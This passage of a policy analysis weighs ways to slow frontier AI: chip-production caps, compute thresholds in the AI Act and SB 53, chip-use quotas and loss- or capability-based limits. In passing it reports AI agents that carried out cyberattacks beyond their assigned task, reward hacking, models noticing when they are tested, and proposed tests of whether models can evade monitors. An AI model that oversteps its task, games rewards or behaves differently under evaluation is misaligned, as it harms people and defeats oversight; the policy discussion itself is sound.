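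The packaging shortage and a cap differ most in their effect on new suppliers. The shortage led TSMC to expand and drew in Intel and other suppliers. A cap would forbid that response in the countries that signed it, but the incentive to add supply would remain there and grow stronger everywhere else. Smuggling would also become more profitable.

A cap on chip output would last as long as governments enforced it, whereas an accidental shortage ends when new factories open. How quickly output recovered after a cap ended would depend on whether the factories already existed. If they were only idle, finished chips could start arriving about four months after a government stopped enforcing the cap, roughly the time that logic fabrication and packaging take. If companies had never built them, the wait would be several years. Countries worried about a partner leaving the agreement would prefer a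 cap that prevented construction, but chipmakers would fight it much harder.

### Whether a pause stores up a later jump

A common objection to pauses is that progress continues unseen and arrives all at once when the limit is lifted. The strength of this objection depends on what accumulates during the pause.

Governments might limit each training run to 10^26 FLOP for two years but let companies keep buying chips. If chip sales grew 2.5-fold a year, they would reach 6.25 times their original rate by the end of the two years. A developer could start a run several times larger than any before it on the day the limit ended. The objection fits this case best, and the possibility of such a jump is a good reason to raise a training limit in steps.

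A production cap would allow much less catching up once it was lifted, because the industry would have to make the missing chips at its usual pace. There would still be some, since designers could save up better designs, and perhaps stocks of memory, while the cap was in place.

Unused algorithmic improvements would also accumulate less than the objection assumes if developers were still allowed to train up to the limit. They would use each improvement as they found it, and the public would see models getting better the whole time. A total ban on training would hide more progress, because ideas could accumulate untested, but researchers would also find fewer good methods, since they find them largely by experiment.

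The usual reply is that the time gained is valuable even if a jump follows. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in his September essay, quoted in The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment, the work of making AI systems act as intended. He described current models as an almost endless source of insight into what can go wrong, so researchers would have plenty to study without larger ones.

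That reply is convincing only if somebody does the work. During an eight-month delay caused by a chip shortage, developers would probably continue the same commercial research with less hardware. A deliberate pause could at least come with conditions for ending it, such as a test that monitoring tools have to pass.

### Compute thresholds in current law

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has to evaluate the model, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year.

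*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, defends compute thresholds as a first filter. Developers can estimate the FLOP before training begins, long before anyone can test the model, and regulators can then look closely at the few models above the threshold. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, from late 2024, adds that without this filter every startup would face rules meant for the largest companies. It suggests setting the threshold just above current models, testing any model that crosses it, and raising it if the tests find nothing dangerous.

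The best-known criticism of compute thresholds is *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), by the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker. Hooker argued that fixed thresholds are likely to fail because "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). California's governor, Gavin Newsom, also questioned thresholds when he vetoed an AI bill in 2024, but in 2025 he signed SB 53, which includes one.

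*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) notes that a group of influential Chinese scholars has also called for compute thresholds.

### How the laws count fine-tuning

Both laws count the total compute used to train a model, so a developer can't stay under either threshold by splitting the training into stages. SB 53 counts the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. The preamble to the AI Act mentions pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data as part of the Act's total.

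The rules are looser when one company modifies another's model. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the company making the changes generally becomes responsible for the result as a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, so hardly anyone who fine-tunes a model would reach that threshold. Yet a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards.

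The draft agreement sets a fixed limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of old models, which is 1% of the compute used to train a 10^25 FLOP model. This limit would allow most ordinary fine-tuning but block the long reinforcement learning that has produced many recent gains.

Distillation is harder to count, because a developer can train a new model on a stronger model's answers and get similar abilities with much less compute. A count of training compute also leaves out the compute a model uses for long reasoning after training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers adding this to the total, but a model's legal status would then depend on how each customer used it. The problem is partly limited because an older model may not be able to make good use of 100,000 times as much compute.

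### Models that lawmakers did not expect to miss

In 2024 supporters could fairly say that the most capable language models had also used the most training compute. Forecasters expected more and more models to cross the thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave a median projection of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. It focused mainly on the risk that regulators would have too many models to supervise.

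There were already signs of the opposite problem. By early March 2025, Anthropic had told Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (quoted in Willison, 2025). The company said that later models would be much bigger, but most of its 2026 models were still under 10^26 FLOP, SB 53's threshold.

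According to IT之家, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that because of the 10^26 threshold, the rules did not cover the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

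Hooker's criticism of fixed thresholds has held up well. Cutting the threshold tenfold is easy, but it offsets only about 15 months of algorithmic progress at the sixfold annual rate. The law would then need another cut, and each cut would cover more small developers unless the revenue test excluded them. Thresholds can still serve as a first filter if someone can change them quickly. Under the draft agreement, for example, the head of the technical body could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

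### Limits on how companies use their chips

Several American proposals from 2026 would restrict what laboratories do with chips rather than the chips themselves. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026), published in August for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sets out several options. It responds to an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on ways to "pace" AI, or control how fast it advances.

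Their simplest option is a temporary pause, enforced by making companies spend all their computing power on serving outside users. A longer-lasting version would reserve perhaps 70% for those users and 25% for safety research. Companies would have to publish the code and results of that research so that nobody could use its share for secret work on capabilities.

That would leave 5% for everything else. Based on figures for the end of 2025, 5% of Anthropic's computing power could still complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about seven weeks. The rule would restrict experiments much more. OpenAI used about half its compute for research in 2025, so the unrestricted 5% would be about a tenth of what its researchers had.

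Auditors would have to decide which work counts as capabilities research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather include some harmless work than miss real capabilities research. They also exclude activities that need little compute, which keeps the auditors' job manageable but exempts clever ideas that researchers can test on a small scale.

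### Pacing by measured capability

A limit could also apply to what models can do. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing it on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their systems. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for its newest models.

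Loss has one clear advantage over FLOP: it falls when algorithms improve. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes a METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity, who thought loss was a much better basis for pacing than compute alone for that reason.

Kaplan, replying for Anthropic in December, welcomed the data but argued against relying on loss, which doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026) points out in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that a cap on loss would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Companies also measure loss on different data, so a loss of 0.8 at one isn't comparable with a loss of 0.8 at another.

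Kaplan also worries that a cap on pretraining might push developers towards smaller base models with more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of the intended goal. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that larger models behaved slightly better in Anthropic's own automated tests, with misalignment scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence because, as Kaplan cautions, models have also become better at noticing when they are being tested.

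Developers could also game a loss limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) observe in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that someone could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. They still think a loss limit would be better than nothing.

Kaplan would combine several measurements:

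- a general capability score taken after all training, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index
- direct tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it
- a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research

Auditors based inside each company would check the results. Kaplan also supports a waiting period before a company uses a new model to help build the next one. Lifland and colleagues suggest about nine months for a similar rule.

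A capability limit would track the danger more closely than a FLOP limit, but nobody can test a model before it exists. Scher and colleagues say they would have preferred a capability limit but chose FLOP for that reason. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in November that testing is also getting harder (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing index is a true scale, where each additional point means the same improvement. A rule allowing an increase of ten points a year might therefore permit a harmless change one year and a dangerous one the next.

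Regulators could combine the two approaches. They could use planned FLOP to decide which training runs to monitor, then use capability tests on the finished model to decide whether the developer may start a larger run.

### Slowing down with or without China

Amodei supports pacing but rejects a pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower capability gains so that safety work could keep up, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed him. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with speed limits on self-improving AI but called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) asked whether Amodei would still oppose a pause that included every country. The question is fair because a treaty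 would address Amodei's objection about rivals but not his belief that companies can build AI safely.

Governments have been less receptive. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the September proposal and that Chinese leader Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". Amodei notes that the two governments have since set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but this is a much smaller step than inspecting each other's data centres.

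Scher and colleagues thought that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. ChinaTalk puts the American lead at six to seven months but expects an American slowdown to slow Chinese progress too, because Chinese laboratories copy American methods and learn from American models. It estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without that help.

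If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the rate used earlier, halving American laboratories' computing power would set them back roughly three months. Cutting their research compute to a tenth, as the 5% rule might, would set them back about ten months. A moderate cut would preserve some of the American lead even if China didn't slow down. A severe cut would be safe only if ChinaTalk is right about how much Chinese laboratories depend on American progress.

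However, no lead may ever seem large enough for the United States to slow AI development. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead the country would need to be, and none of them had a clear answer.
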